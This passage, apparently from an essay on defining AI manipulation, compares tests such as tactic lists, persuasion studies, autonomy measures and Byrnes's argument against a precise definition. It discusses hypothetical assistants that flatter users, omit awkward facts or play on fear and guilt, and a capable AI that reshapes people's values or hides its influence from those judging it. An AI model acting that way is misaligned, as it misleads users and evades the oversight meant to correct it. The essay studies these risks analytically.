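Now suppose the regulator counts tactics from the list of eight. It would object to the coach's appeal to fear and the companion's appeal to guilt, but also to Helen's assistant, which is doing what she asked. Marcus's chatbot, which flatters him, and Omar's assistant, which leaves out the awkward facts, would both pass because neither tactic is on the list. Omar could lose thousands of pounds on a heat pump even though his assistant used none of the eight tactics. The model that Akbulut and colleagues told not to deceive anyone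 was in a similar position to Omar's assistant, and on public policy it changed people's views about as well as the version they told to manipulate.

Measuring changes of belief would not show whether someone was manipulated either. Someone who moves her savings to the safer fund has changed her mind, but perhaps for excellent reasons. Akbulut and colleagues recognise this and call what they measured "persuasive efficacy" instead of manipulative efficacy.

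Other researchers start from secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert and exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgments. A test mainly for hidden influence would probably catch Omar's assistant but miss Wanda's companion, which pleads openly.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) relies on an idea of autonomy. The researchers used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that the user might form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't authentically her own, or act in ways that didn't fit her values. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 showed severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it; one said "it wasn't me". Users rated conversations with more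 potential for these effects higher than average, which fits the findings about flattery.

This standard handles Helen's case well, because Sharma and colleagues don't think deferring to an AI is wrong in itself. It would count against both the coach and the flatterer, since each leaves someone with a false belief. But it would also count against a chatbot that made an honest mistake, and it gives little reason to object to the insurer's reminder, which leaves the user with true beliefs and leads to a sensible action.

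Shen and colleagues probably have the best of these approaches on this point, because they ask separately whether an influence is manipulation and whether it is wrong. To judge whether it is wrong, they consider whether it benefits the user, how vulnerable she is, how much power the other side has over her and whether she can undo what she did. Their answers are open to dispute, but their moral assumptions are explicit. Someone who thinks the frightening coach is justified can say so without denying that it manipulates Denise.

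### Can anyone define manipulation for an AI?

A test for a product on sale can be rough. Building a very capable AI that *wants* not to manipulate people is harder, because it might find ways of influencing them that nobody thought to rule out. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that manipulation has any definition precise enough for this purpose. His argument runs roughly as follows.

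1. People's goals aren't fixed, and almost anything an AI tells them may change those goals, including plain facts. So the AI needs a way to tell good changes (counsel) from bad ones (manipulation).
2. We ordinarily tell them apart by asking whose free will an action came from. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob.
3. This treats a person's will as a starting point with no causes behind it, and nothing in the world is like that.
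4. The better an AI understands people, the more it will see all their desires as the results of causes. The distinction will then do less and less to restrain it.

Byrnes adds that people who are good at influencing others seldom think of themselves as manipulators and instead call what they do inspiration or leadership. An AI with a strong aim of its own might likewise gradually change what people want while regarding everything it did as helpful advice.

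Byrnes considers several replacements for the ordinary idea. We could forbid the AI from changing what people would have wanted without it, but that would rule out telling them important truths. We could ask what they would conclude after ideal reflection, but he doesn't know how to train an AI to care about something so abstract. Or we could build an AI that doesn't care what people end up believing. He thinks such an AI would be a poor teacher, since explaining something difficult requires caring whether the other person understands it.

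The third step seems to prove less than it might, because most explanations of what is wrong with manipulation don't need a will without causes. Denise's real risk is one in 50 whether or not her choices have causes, and the companion app's teaser would fail if the app admitted that it had nothing to say. One commenter makes a similar point about deception, which we can describe as saying false things that predictably lead someone to act for the speaker's ends. Byrnes replies that he did not mean to rest everything on free will and that he also looked for other definitions. He is right that these simpler descriptions don't cover everything. Daphne led Gabby from option B to option D using only honest reasons, and an AI could change somebody's deepest values in the same way over several years.

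Another commenter gives the most promising reply, that an AI may not need a precise definition if people make the difficult judgments themselves. They could tell it not to influence them in ways *they* would consider manipulative, and to report anything doubtful before doing it. If it reported that it planned to keep describing one possible future in the most attractive terms, they could tell it not to. They would have to judge in advance because, as Byrnes notes, someone who has been brainwashed will be very happy about it afterwards.

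A third commenter objects that a clever enough system could choose methods that people wouldn't recognise as manipulation, or could keep them from ever asking. The first worry is serious even if the AI answers every question truthfully, because people can only forbid what they understand. Byrnes is unsure how bad the problem is. He is thinking of a future AI with motives loosely modelled on human ones, and doesn't say whether the reply would work for today's language models.

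For the six behaviours, human judgment seems good enough. A company can tell its companion app to say goodbye when the user does, and anyone can check whether it does. The reply is much weaker for an AI that understands people far better than they understand it, because it would be influencing the people who judge its behaviour.
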